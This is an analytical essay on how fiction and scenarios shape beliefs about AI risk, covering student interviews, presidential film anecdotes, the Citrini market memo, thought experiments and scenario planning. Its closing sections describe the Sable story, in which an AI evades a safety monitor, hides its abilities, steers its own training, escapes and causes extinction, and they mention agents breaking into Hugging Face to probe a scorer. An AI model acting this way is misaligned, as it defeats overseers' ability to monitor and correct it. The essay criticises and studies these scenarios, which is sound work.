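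Some students used science fiction plots without liking the genre or even watching it. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without being asked. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had referred to it. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it", one student said. If people absorb the plot of *The Terminator* from jokes and memes, it influences even those who have never seen it, so surveys that compare heavy viewers with light ones will underestimate the effect of films.

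The students mostly doubted the futures that were easy to picture, although research on the simulation heuristic suggests that such futures should seem likely. They considered the films exaggerated, and several explained that filmmakers need conflict to attract an audience, which is also Bostrom's argument. They thought the dull futures with helpful robots were the most achievable. Good-story bias should have led them to favor the exciting futures, so they either avoided this bias or corrected for it.

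Most of them thought that films exaggerate real problems. Only six called science fiction completely unrealistic, and only two called it highly realistic. They typically placed anything resembling a film disaster 100 to 200 years in the future. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to the films' gloom, which Vicsek and Pinter call a "boomerang" effect.

Films may mislead these students by making serious danger from AI seem remote. Vicsek and Pinter point out that people may dismiss real concerns because those concerns resemble film plots. A student who has learned to heavily discount every film disaster may also discount a researcher's warning of something similar. But the interviews can't show that films are why the students put the danger so far in the future. The students might have said 100 years anyway, and the interviewers had asked them to think 50 to 100 years ahead.

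The cause of the imagination gap is also uncertain. Films may have produced it, or disaster may just be easier to describe than happiness. A writer can describe a burning city in one sentence, but describing a good society requires explaining how people work, vote and bring up children. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking people about a technology that few films depict and seeing whether the gap is smaller.

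Films mattered less in the later interviews. By then many students had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they talked more about misinformation, unfair decisions and jobs. Some felt that using AI had shown how silly the films were. Others wondered what would come next if a machine could already hold a conversation. Hardly anyone had such experience when Yudkowsky wrote his essay in 2007, so people probably have more besides films to base their beliefs about AI on now.

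Vicsek and Pinter want people to practice imagining good futures. One method is "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. This could help people decide what to aim for, but it would not help them judge what is likely. Tetlock's experts became worse forecasters after imagining more possibilities.

### Two presidents at Camp David

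A film could matter a great deal without changing public opinion if the right person saw it. People who believe in the power of science fiction often cite Ronald Reagan's response to *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war while playing what he thinks is a game. The journalist Fred Kaplan gives the fullest account in his 2016 book *Dark Territory*. Reagan watched the film at Camp David in June 1983. A few days later, he described the plot to a meeting of officials and members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported back a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

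Reagan retold the film's plot as he asked his question, which is good evidence that the film prompted it. The evidence that the film led to the directive is weaker, because the directive came fifteen months later and specialists had been warning about the problem for years. One of them, Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, had written about it in 1967 and later advised the film's screenwriters. Without *WarGames*, the government might have acted later or differently, but it would probably have had to act eventually.

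Reagan also avoided the mistake that Yudkowsky described. The film prompted him to ask a question, and he had someone find out the answer. The directive dealt with a real weakness, people breaking into computers, but not with the other danger in the film, a computer that can't distinguish a game from a war.

The story about Joe Biden is much weaker. In October 2023, he signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI that tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Reed said that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, he saw plenty more to worry about in the film.

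Biden was evidently already worried about AI when the film opened in July 2023. The White House had published principles for using AI the previous October, and Biden had joined a meeting with the heads of leading AI companies in May. Aides had also shown him fake images of himself and software that clones voices. The film may have added to his concern, but it can't have started the policy, and Reed did not claim it had.

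Anecdotes like these also spread because they are good stories, whether or not they are accurate. Reporters will repeat one about a film changing a president's mind more often than an account of officials drafting an order over several months.

### "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

In February 2026, a fictional story about AI seemed to move the stock market. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028. Citrini Research, a small research firm, wrote it after discussions with the investor Alap Shah and published it online on Sunday, February 22. In the preface, the firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

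In the story, AI works as well as its makers hoped. Companies replace office workers with AI agents, and the dismissed workers spend less. Businesses that sell to them lose revenue, so they cut more jobs and spend the savings on more AI. By June 2028, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38% from its peak. No machine hates anyone or fights a war. The memo alludes to Bostrom only once, in a joke about shopping agents that go looking for "bigger paperclips".

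The memo looks much more like evidence than a film does. It names real companies and gives exact figures for their future results, some in invented headlines credited to the news agency Bloomberg. It describes how DoorDash, the food delivery company, loses its business to cheap rivals because AI agents don't stick to one app. Such detail makes a story more convincing but less probable.

On the Monday after the article was published, the Dow Jones index fell 821 points, or less than 2%, and DoorDash fell 6.6%, according to Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a financial technology newsletter. The Independent's *Doomsday AI report goes viral after warning the importance of human intelligence* (2026) said the article had caused share prices to tumble. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously wrote that fiction may have "partly caused"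 the dip.

Given the timing and the publicity, Citrini probably had some effect, but investors had other reasons to be nervous. Bloomberg noted that fears about AI had set off several waves of selling over the previous year. Earlier the same month, an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer had warned office workers to be afraid, and Fortune (2026) reported that it drew 85 million views. Attributing the whole fall to Citrini would require knowing what the market would have done that Monday without it.

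The best clue to whether the memo mattered would be which shares fell. The financial news site Oninvest reported that every stock named in the memo dropped several percent, but the memo also names companies that do well in the story, such as the chipmaker Nvidia. If those fell as much as the companies the story harms, investors were probably not reacting to what happens in the story. A proper test would compare the harmed companies with similar companies that the story doesn't mention. DoorDash's fall fits the idea that the memo mattered, since the memo singled it out, but one company isn't enough to establish this.

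Even if the memo caused the entire fall, investors need not have believed it. If they thought the scenario would cost them 38% of their money, raising its probability by only five percentage points would justify a fall of 1.9%, which is about how much the Dow fell. Some may have sold without changing their view of AI, because they expected other people to panic.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion and repeated the familiar account of thousands of Americans fleeing their homes. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, and because investors in 2026 knew they were reading about an imaginary 2028.

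There is better evidence that the memo changed how some professionals worked. The asset manager Aberdeen Investments added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to the list of risks in its *Global Macro Research* and said that it took inspiration from Citrini. Its economists rebuilt the story on economic reasoning that they considered more coherent. The probabilities of Aberdeen's scenarios add up to more than 100%, as those of Tetlock's experts did, but this is legitimate in Aberdeen's case because several of the shocks could happen within the same three years.

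The trading firm Citadel Securities answered the memo within days. Its strategist Frank Flight used current economic data to argue against the scenario (Fortune, 2026). Citrini had set out its reasoning step by step, so Flight could dispute the steps, which no one can do with a share price or a viewer's unease about robots.

### Which way films push

The evidence strongly supports a modest version of Yudkowsky's complaint, which is that films supply many of the images that people, including those who have never seen the films, use when they talk about AI. There is much less evidence that films have made the public greatly overestimate the danger. Surveys of viewers have had mixed results, and the effects they found are mostly small or limited to fans.

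Films may instead lead people to underestimate the danger, as they perhaps did with the Budapest students, who thought it was a century or two away. The evidence is a small number of interviews, and the students underestimated the danger only if it is nearer than that. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible could take the same interviews as a sign that Hollywood films don't mislead young people.

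An experiment could test both possibilities by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator* or an unrelated film. A few weeks later, researchers would ask them how likely it is that AI will develop aims that clash with human control, that people will fail to stop it in time, and that people will lose the conflict that follows. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky were right about human-like villains and winnable fights, the *Terminator* group should give a higher answer to the first question and lower answers to the other two. A survey that asks only whether people support or oppose AI could miss this change because the errors would partly cancel out.

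## When an invented case is a fair argument

AI safety writers warned people not to learn about AI from stories, and then told a good many stories about AI themselves. Critics who see hypocrisy in this are making an argument with three premises:

1. Safety writers said that an invented story is not evidence about the real world.
2. They tell invented stories to persuade people that AI is dangerous.
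3. In their texts, the stories do the work of evidence.

The conclusion is that safety writers commit the error they named.

The first two premises are true, but they don't prove the charge unless the stories are used as evidence. A physics teacher who asks a class to imagine a puck sliding forever across perfect ice also tells an invented story to persuade, and nobody accuses her of making up data.

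In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded a company called Mechanize that wants to automate work with AI, criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complain that they expected a book with that title to be full of evidence but found parables. But they also write that the book relies on vague theoretical arguments "illustrated through lengthy parables and analogies". If the parables only illustrate arguments, a critic has to answer the arguments. Barnett and colleagues try to do this in the more important part of their essay.

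Even a successful charge of hypocrisy would not refute the original warning. A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking causes cancer. The critics need the warning to be correct, because otherwise the safety writers have made no error. A critic who wins the argument must therefore ignore *The Terminator* as well as the safety writers' stories. Hypocrisy matters more when people have to take someone's word for something, since a doctor who smokes may not believe her own advice. But anyone can check Yudkowsky's reasoning about fiction.

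### Four uses of an invented case

To find out whether a story is doing the work of evidence, a reader can ask what claim it supports, and what would have to be true outside the story for that support to hold. Suppose a security consultant tells a bank's directors a story about thieves who tunnel into the vault over a holiday weekend. She could be doing any of four things:

- **Illustrating an argument.** She has already shown from the building's plans that the vault's floor is thinner than its walls. The story helps the directors picture the danger, and she could drop it without weakening her case.
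- **Refuting a universal claim.** One director has said that nobody can reach the money without going through the door. A tunnel only has to be possible for him to be wrong.
- **Checking a plan for gaps.** The bank's plan is that a guard will hear intruders and call the police, but no guard works on holidays. The directors can see the gap without knowing how often thieves dig tunnels.
- **Supporting a probability.** She says that a tunnel robbery is likely enough to justify spending a million dollars on a new floor. For this she needs evidence from outside the story, such as records of past robberies.

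One way to tell these uses apart is to write the opposite story, in which the thieves hit a water pipe and go home. The director is still wrong about the door, the bank still has no guard on holidays, and the floor is still thin. But if the consultant offered her story as a reason to expect a robbery, the opposite story is just as good a reason not to expect one.

A story can have several uses, and they are easy to confuse. The consultant may prove only that a tunnel is possible, while the directors leave believing that one is likely. The experiments on imagining events suggest that this will often happen, even if she never mentions likelihood. A writer who tells a vivid story to make a modest point should therefore also state the point outside the story.

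One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the behavior in question might not appear until AI is very capable. The reader argued that if a person can work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, that is reason enough to worry that a superhuman AI might do it. This is a good answer to the claim that training would always expose a misaligned AI, but it does not show that deception is likely, let alone that everyone will die.

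### Thought experiments

A thought experiment is an invented case used to test a general claim, not to predict what will happen. *Learning through fictional narratives in art and science* calls Galileo's tower perhaps the most famous example in science. It was meant to refute Aristotle's view that heavier bodies fall faster. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one and both are dropped from a tower, the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster. Galileo could therefore show that Aristotle's rule contradicts itself without dropping any stones.

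A newer case concerns the belief that Newton's laws, together with the present state of things, determine everything that happens next. If an object is at rest on top of a perfectly symmetrical dome of the right shape, Newton's laws allow it to stay there forever, but they also allow it to start sliding in any direction without a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* calls this probably the simplest example of its kind. The example counts against the belief even though nobody could build such a dome, because the belief was about what the laws permit.

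Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks people can learn about nature from thought experiments without looking at it because thought experiments are "merely picturesque arguments". The knowledge comes from the premises, stated or unstated, and ordinary reasoning leads from them to the result. On this view, a story can show people what follows from their beliefs, but it can't make a false premise true. A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the premises and ask what supports each one.

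The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem wanted to forbid thought experiments in science because they are no substitute for real ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as almost alone in this. He was right about questions that only measurement can answer. Galileo's thought experiment about falling stones shows that Aristotle's rule contradicts itself, but you can't use it to work out how many seconds a stone takes to reach the ground.

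According to Milligan (2019), in *Thought Experiments and Novels*, a thought experiment fails when it neither gives people knowledge they could state nor contributes to an argument. By that standard, a story about AI that leaves readers frightened but unable to say why fails as a thought experiment, even if it is good fiction.

The same rules apply to cases borrowed from novels and films. Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* points out that a philosopher who needs an example can take a real case, invent one or borrow one from fiction, and argues that borrowing sometimes has advantages. A borrowed case can refute a universal claim as well as an invented one. If someone says that a computer can't be dangerous as long as it follows its orders, HAL 9000 is a fair reply, because two sets of orders may conflict. Yudkowsky's objection applies to people who go further and treat HAL as something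 that happened.

### What economists learn from imaginary markets

Economists use models of invented worlds to explain the real one, which is more ambitious than using an invented case to refute a claim. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines how they can justify this. Sugden builds such models himself, and he admitted to a slight doubt about whether he was only playing a game.

One of his two examples is George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Only the owner knows how good a car is. At a price of $8,000, owners will sell only cars worth $8,000 or less to them. These are worth $4,000 to their owners on average, and so $6,000 to buyers, who won't pay $8,000. At any lower price *p*, the average car for sale is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a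 buyer, so nobody buys. The market collapses even though every car would be worth more to a new owner. If owners knew as little as buyers, a car would be worth $5,000 on average to an owner and $7,500 to a buyer, and they could agree on a price in between.

The other example comes from Thomas Schelling, who in 1978 asked readers to scatter pennies and dimes over a board of 64 squares, leaving some empty. The rule might be that at least a third of a coin's neighbors must be of its own kind. The reader moves any coin that breaks the rule to the nearest empty square that satisfies it. The coins soon separate into sharply divided areas, even though the rule allows up to two-thirds of a coin's neighbors to be of the other kind. Sugden repeated the exercise on a computer and got the same result.

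Schelling's checkerboard model shows, with no data about any real city, that a city can be sharply segregated even if it isn't full of people who want sharp segregation. But Schelling also wanted to explain why American cities are segregated, and the model can't do that alone, because discrimination by landlords or banks could produce the same pattern. Sugden calls the step from the model to the real world an "inductive leap". It is like expecting Cleveland to resemble Baltimore and Philadelphia, except that the inference starts from an imaginary city.

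Models like these are stories reduced to the few features that their authors think decide the outcome. Sugden gives two main reasons for trusting one. The first is that its result survives changes to the details, such as replacing the squares on Schelling's board with triangles. Making such changes helps to identify which assumptions the result depends on. The second is that the model is credible in the way that a realistic novel is. Readers know that the novel's events didn't happen, but they object if someone acts out of character. Sugden likewise objects to a model in which people are brilliant in one situation and follow crude rules of thumb in another for no apparent reason, because he suspects that the author chose the assumptions to get the result.

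This standard is useful for stories about AI but dangerous to rely on alone. A plot may seem natural only because people have seen it before, a mistake Bostrom called good-story bias. Sugden guards against this by also requiring the assumptions to fit what people know about real causes. Akerlof could point to real markets and laboratory experiments in which prices settle where supply meets demand. No one has observed a superintelligence, so stories about one can't yet meet that requirement, although stories about weaker AI systems can.

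The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, in *Models*, compares models to parables, short invented stories that make a point by analogy. Unlike a fable, which usually states its moral, a parable needs an interpretation from outside the story. To apply the used-car story to health insurance, as Akerlof did, someone has to argue that sick people know more about their health than insurers do. A parable about AI likewise needs a separate argument that AI resembles whatever is in the parable.

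### Three stories about misaligned AI

Bostrom's paperclip machine is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine would choose good goals. The example only has to be possible, so it doesn't matter that no company would build a superintelligence to make paperclips. Telling the opposite story, in which the machine grows wise and loses interest in paperclips, doesn't answer the objection, because one exception is enough to refute the claim.

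Some philosophers think any highly intelligent mind would recognize moral truths and act on them, so they would say the paperclip machine is impossible. Norton's account explains why the story can't prove them wrong: it assumes that a mind can be brilliant and still care only about paperclips. To support that assumption, Bostrom needs his separate argument that greater intelligence would not lead a machine to better goals. Even if the machine is possible, the story doesn't show how likely engineers are to build anything like it.

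In "What failure looks like" (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe without a sudden attack by a malicious machine. In the first part, people use AI to pursue whatever they can easily measure. Reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading voters is easier than helping them work out what they want. As AI gets better at improving the numbers, people gradually lose the ability to steer society by anything else. In the second part, some AI systems learn to seek influence, and behave well because that helps them get it. Then, during a war or some other crisis, many of them fail at once and people can't recover control.

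Christiano's account is most useful for checking a plan. Suppose a government intends to let companies deploy AI everywhere and to switch it off when it does something plainly hostile. In the first part of the story, the AI never does anything plainly hostile, and in the second, it does so when people already depend on the systems they need to switch off. The government has to explain how its plan would handle both situations, even if it thinks the story unlikely.

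But Christiano also thought that failure would probably look more like this than like the usual picture of a sudden takeover. This claim about probability needs outside evidence, and there is some for one part of the scenario. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge them, which is a clear case of pursuing the measure instead of the purpose. The incident is not evidence that whole societies will lose control in this way.

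The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen published the story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" in 2022. The title alludes to Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft Office. In the story, an automated search for better AI produces a system that reads about a paperclip-making AI, comes to act like it, escapes onto the internet and takes over. Gwern linked many of the steps to real research on machine learning.

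The links strengthen the story as a reply to people who say that nothing in current AI research could lead to a takeover, because they show that many of the techniques exist. They are much weaker evidence that the whole story is likely. A paper can show that a model did something in a laboratory, but the story also requires the AI to do it secretly, at the right moment and after every earlier step has worked.

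Mixing research with invention also makes the two harder to tell apart. The philosopher James Harold discusses a similar problem with William Styron's novel about Nat Turner, who led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831. Styron researched the history carefully but also made things up, and a reader can't tell which parts are true without consulting other sources. Gwern's links let readers check the research, which is more than most novelists offer, but no source can confirm the invented parts.

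### Several futures instead of one

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go. In scenario planning, people write several contrasting ones and ask how a plan would do in each. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help British officials test their policies, has five:

| Scenario | Progress in AI by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Few people use AI widely, and security measures contain most harms |
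| Open Frontier | Slows | Many use it, and security measures struggle to contain the harms |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | The economy booms, and humans still oversee most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | Many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates rapidly | Misaligned AI poses severe risks, and competition pushes safety aside |

The office says these scenarios are not predictions and that it did not try to estimate their likelihood. Nobody could infer a likelihood from the list anyway, because of how the office selected the scenarios. For an earlier set, it chose five major uncertainties and imagined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the ones that made no sense, leaving 13, and asked experts to vote for the five most diverse and informative. The 2026 set uses the same approach with six uncertainties.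 Misaligned AI poses severe risks in one of the five scenarios, but this doesn't mean the risk is 20%.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, is equally open about how it chose its scenarios. It started from nine yes-or-no questions about AI, which give 512 combinations of answers. The combinations it dropped included futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It dropped these because it thought futures with misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered them unlikely. Screenwriters also choose futures for reasons other than probability, but the think tank published its reasons, so readers know not to infer from its scenarios that misuse is likely.

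These scenarios are well suited to checking plans. A retraining program designed for Slow Burn, in which only certain sectors lose jobs, might be far too small for Transformation Economy, and officials can discover this without deciding which future is coming. *Scenarios Overview*, a guide to the method, adds that considering several equally plausible but incompatible futures breaks the habit of treating any one of them as a forecast. That may be too optimistic, since Tetlock's experts rated each future as more likely after imagining it.

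Planners cannot avoid probabilities. They roughly judge probability when they throw out combinations as implausible. Katzke (2024) also argues in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* that most strategies will work in some scenarios but not in others, so someone has to decide which scenarios are more likely.

Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent £50 billion of damage, but only if the Take-Off scenario happens. On average, it is worth buying if the probability of Take-Off is above 1/50, or 2%. Officials don't need to know whether the probability is 10% or 40%, but they do need some reason from outside the scenario to think it is above 2%.

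Good reasons for thinking one future more likely than another may be hard to find. Katzke describes a 2019 forecasting tournament on AI in which the combined predictions narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records argued for months about the risk of extinction, and neither group moved much toward the other. This difficulty is a good argument for preferring plans that work in many different futures, but some decisions will still depend on which future is more likely.

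### The Brookings criticism

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) sharply criticize policy based on imagined futures. They use "futurethink" to mean predicting the effects of AI and other new technologies with fictional scenarios. They worry that frightening scenarios make officials forget to ask how likely they are, and that a few exotic scenarios crowd out many ordinary ones.

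Their best example comes from the Cold War. In 1960, 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, which advised the American military, began with a surprise attack on the United States, although one was very unlikely. Governments that prepare for a surprise attack keep their missiles ready to launch immediately, which makes an accidental war more likely. So a scenario can do harm even if its writers never call it a prediction, because people build institutions around it.

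Montgomery and Nelson also criticize the paperclip story, calling it "extraordinarily implausible" and saying it draws attention away from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. This criticism is much weaker, because they treat the story as a forecast when Bostrom needed only a possible case. A paperclip machine would also have a reason to seize power. In their version, the machine exterminates humanity in a war over resources. Bostrom's 2003 version has no war, so they may have added the sort of fight he complained about in films.

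Montgomery and Nelson want officials to keep imagining. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies did nothing about warnings that aircraft could be used as weapons, partly because they considered the plot highly unlikely. Officials already have stories in their heads, and Montgomery and Nelson think it is better to examine these openly than to be influenced by them without noticing. They praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which showed that hospitals had no room for a rush of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Both problems were worth knowing about even if nobody ever used smallpox as a weapon.

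They also don't think experts can solve the problem by offering numbers instead of stories, since a number without evidence is no better than a story. They quote Yudkowsky's admission that he once gave a 90% probability to AI reaching human level between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He later called this "complete gibberish" and wondered where he had got the figures.

Their advice to keep imagined futures close to the present is harder to accept. They want scenario writers to avoid methods or data that don't yet exist and major breaks in technological trends. This rules out fantasy, but also real surprises. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that the best AI could complete about half the time rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A writer who followed the advice strictly in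 2020 could hardly have prepared anyone for that increase.

Their other proposal, to consider a wider range of futures, including ordinary ones, answers the RAND problem without ruling out surprises. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) also wants more attention paid to futures between utopia and catastrophe, and considers role-playing exercises among the most promising ways to explore them. In a role-play, several people with different aims decide what happens next. If one of them assumes that a government will do nothing while an AI company takes a dangerous step, the person playing the government can intervene.

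## Parables and the Sable story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky warned people in 2007 not to learn from fiction, but his 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains a great deal of it. He wrote the book with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that governments should jointly prevent anyone from building one.

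The first of the book's three parts makes the argument, the second tells the story of an AI called Sable, and the third discusses what people should do. Most chapters outside the story open with a parable. In the chapter on how training shapes an AI's goals, Barnett and colleagues counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink.

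The amount of fiction doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky broke his own rule, because a story can illustrate an argument that would stand without it.

### What Sable does

In the story, Sable is Galvanic's newest AI model. According to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video version of the story, Sable has a long-term memory and mostly reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. It also gets better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic gives it a set of math problems and runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, in which it has as many thoughts as a person would have in about fourteen thousand years.

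Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape, using half a dozen methods that worked on earlier models. But Sable's thinking gradually changes into a form that one of these safeguards doesn't recognize, so no alarm goes off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. It instead solves a few easier problems in a way that will make Galvanic's next round of training strengthen the thoughts Sable wants to keep.

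Later, Sable breaks into Galvanic's systems and replaces a smaller model with one of its own design. It builds another AI that specializes in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves, and in the end everyone dies.

### Motives, odds and timing

Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the book's website that Sable's preferences are meant to be weird and unintended. Sable doesn't hate anyone, and its lack of human motives makes it more like Bostrom's paperclip machine than a film villain such as Agent Smith. But it is a single character who keeps secrets and overcomes obstacles, which gives the story the small cast that John Cramer said fiction needs. Real AI systems may not act as a single agent, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in disagreed about what to do.

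The fight is not winnable either. Yudkowsky and Soares say they made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge. A novelist might want to challenge a hero in the same way, but the choice also helps the argument, since readers could learn nothing about a careful company's safeguards from a story about a reckless one. Yudkowsky and Soares avoided Hollywood's usual error, but they still chose the ending, just as a screenwriter chooses a human victory, so Sable's success is not evidence that a real AI would succeed.

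The crisis has no unmistakable warning and no last-minute decision by a hero. Its timing still owes a lot to the needs of a story. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they set it as soon as possible because the near future is easier to write about, although they are uncertain when such an AI will arrive. They also slowed it down. Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the plot could have jumped from the start of the story's first chapter to its last. They thought this was entirely plausible but would not have felt plausible to readers, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*

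*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites August 6, 1945, when the world learned that an atomic bomb had destroyed a city, as evidence that sudden leaps are possible. The example shows that a new technology can surprise the public, but it is weaker evidence that a technology can leap ahead without its builders noticing, because thousands of people had spent years making the bomb.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the real future to be full of odd details that would confuse readers, so they call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They are unusually frank about good-story bias, which they had to work around. A reader who finds Sable convincing is therefore responding partly to changes that Yudkowsky and Soares made to convince readers.

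### Hard calls and easy calls

In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the Sable story isn't a prediction and that people shouldn't become too attached to one narrative. They note that each choice in a plot may seem plausible, but a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. They call the path a "hard call", but the outcome can still be an "easy call" if nearly every path leads to it. For example, a beginner who plays a top chess program can't predict its moves but can predict who will win.

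They sketch three other ways the story could have started:

- Researchers find a better way for AI to remember or to learn from data, and the resulting systems are far more intelligent than any before them.
- Progress stalls for years and people decide that AI was hype, until someone finds a better algorithm.
- AI improves gradually and spreads through the economy. People patch its faults, and things go mostly well until, on an ordinary Tuesday, the AI systems have become strong enough to take over together.

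The distinction between paths and outcomes is sound, but it does not show that human extinction is an easy call. People can predict the winner of the chess game because they have seen many like it. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so the claim that nearly all paths end in disaster has to come from an argument about how AI works.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than one. They may be right, but a hundred stories would be little better as evidence if the same two people chose every ending, because an optimist could write a hundred with happy endings.

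The video version of the story has the same limitation. AI in Context, a project of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, removed several of Sable's special abilities. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, like current models. AI in Context concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough to create the danger. This is a fair reply to the objection that the story depends on Sable's unusual design. But changing the details is a weaker test here than it is for the economic models Sugden discussed, because scriptwriters can choose an ending without deriving it from a model's rules.

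Yudkowsky and Soares invite skeptics to write their own detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. The exercise is useful because it identifies two key assumptions: that aligning a superintelligence is very hard and that people would lose a conflict with it. Someone who writes a happy ending probably rejects one of them, and another story won't resolve the disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, saying that the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case".

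They also say that the danger feels much more real to some people once they have vividly imagined one path to disaster. Making the danger feel real is a reasonable aim when readers accept an argument but feel nothing about it, but vivid imagining is also how the simulation heuristic leads people astray. Readers could check themselves by writing down their probability of disaster before and after the Sable story. If the second number is higher, they should be able to name something they learned, such as a weakness in a safeguard they had trusted.

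### The argument without Sable

The commenter S.K. summarized the book chapter by chapter while defending it against Barnett and colleagues. According to this summary, the book argues that humanity's special power is its intelligence, and that nobody understands the inside of an AI well enough to know why it acts as it does. A machine can steer the world toward a goal without humanlike parts. At best, its goals match whatever its training happened to reward, which may differ from what its developers wanted. Those goals are hard to predict and unlikely to include human flourishing, so the AI comes into conflict with people and wins.

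Sable appears in none of these steps, so removing the three chapters about it would not change how well the conclusion follows.

Much depends on the claim about goals. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that companies can make chatbots behave well for most users. They ask what mechanisms produce this behavior, and what those mechanisms would lead a superintelligence to pursue. Their main comparison is with evolution, which "trained" humans to have as many children as possible, yet humans invented birth control. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because its good behavior may have causes that would not lead it to leave people even a small share of the world's resources.

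The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, examines this argument without the story. He reduces it to two claims, that AI systems will have alien motives and that this will lead to catastrophe. He has some sympathy for the first but doubts the second. Image-recognition programs, for example, make mistakes no human would, yet many are reliable enough to use. An AI that relentlessly pursues its own long-term goals might be safe only if those goals are exactly right. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, which leaves more room for error.

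Carlsmith, who disclosed that he was about to join the AI company Anthropic, admits that it would still be extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have strange motives. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can make such systems obedient. They and Carlsmith disagree about what training can achieve, and Sable's escape doesn't help decide who is right.

The argument therefore holds without the story, but the certainty of the book's title is harder to defend. If AI has an 80% chance of having alien motives, and a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the chance of a catastrophe from alien motives is 40%. That would still be a strong reason not to build a superintelligence. S.K. argues that a 20% chance of genocide would be too high even if the other 80% were utopia.

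### Mechanize's objections

Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in this dispute, because the policies that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend could end Mechanize's plans. They don't hide the conflict, and their essay opens by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. Yudkowsky and Soares also have an interest, since they have devoted their careers to warning about AI. Readers therefore have a reason to check both sides' claims, and they can check most of them without trusting either side.

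The essay criticizes the parables for making the premises hard to find or test. S.K. concedes that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor is an "unfortunate quirk" that makes the arguments less persuasive, but denies that it makes them irrelevant. The summary partly supports S.K., because it states the premises in a few sentences, but it doesn't settle whether they can be tested.

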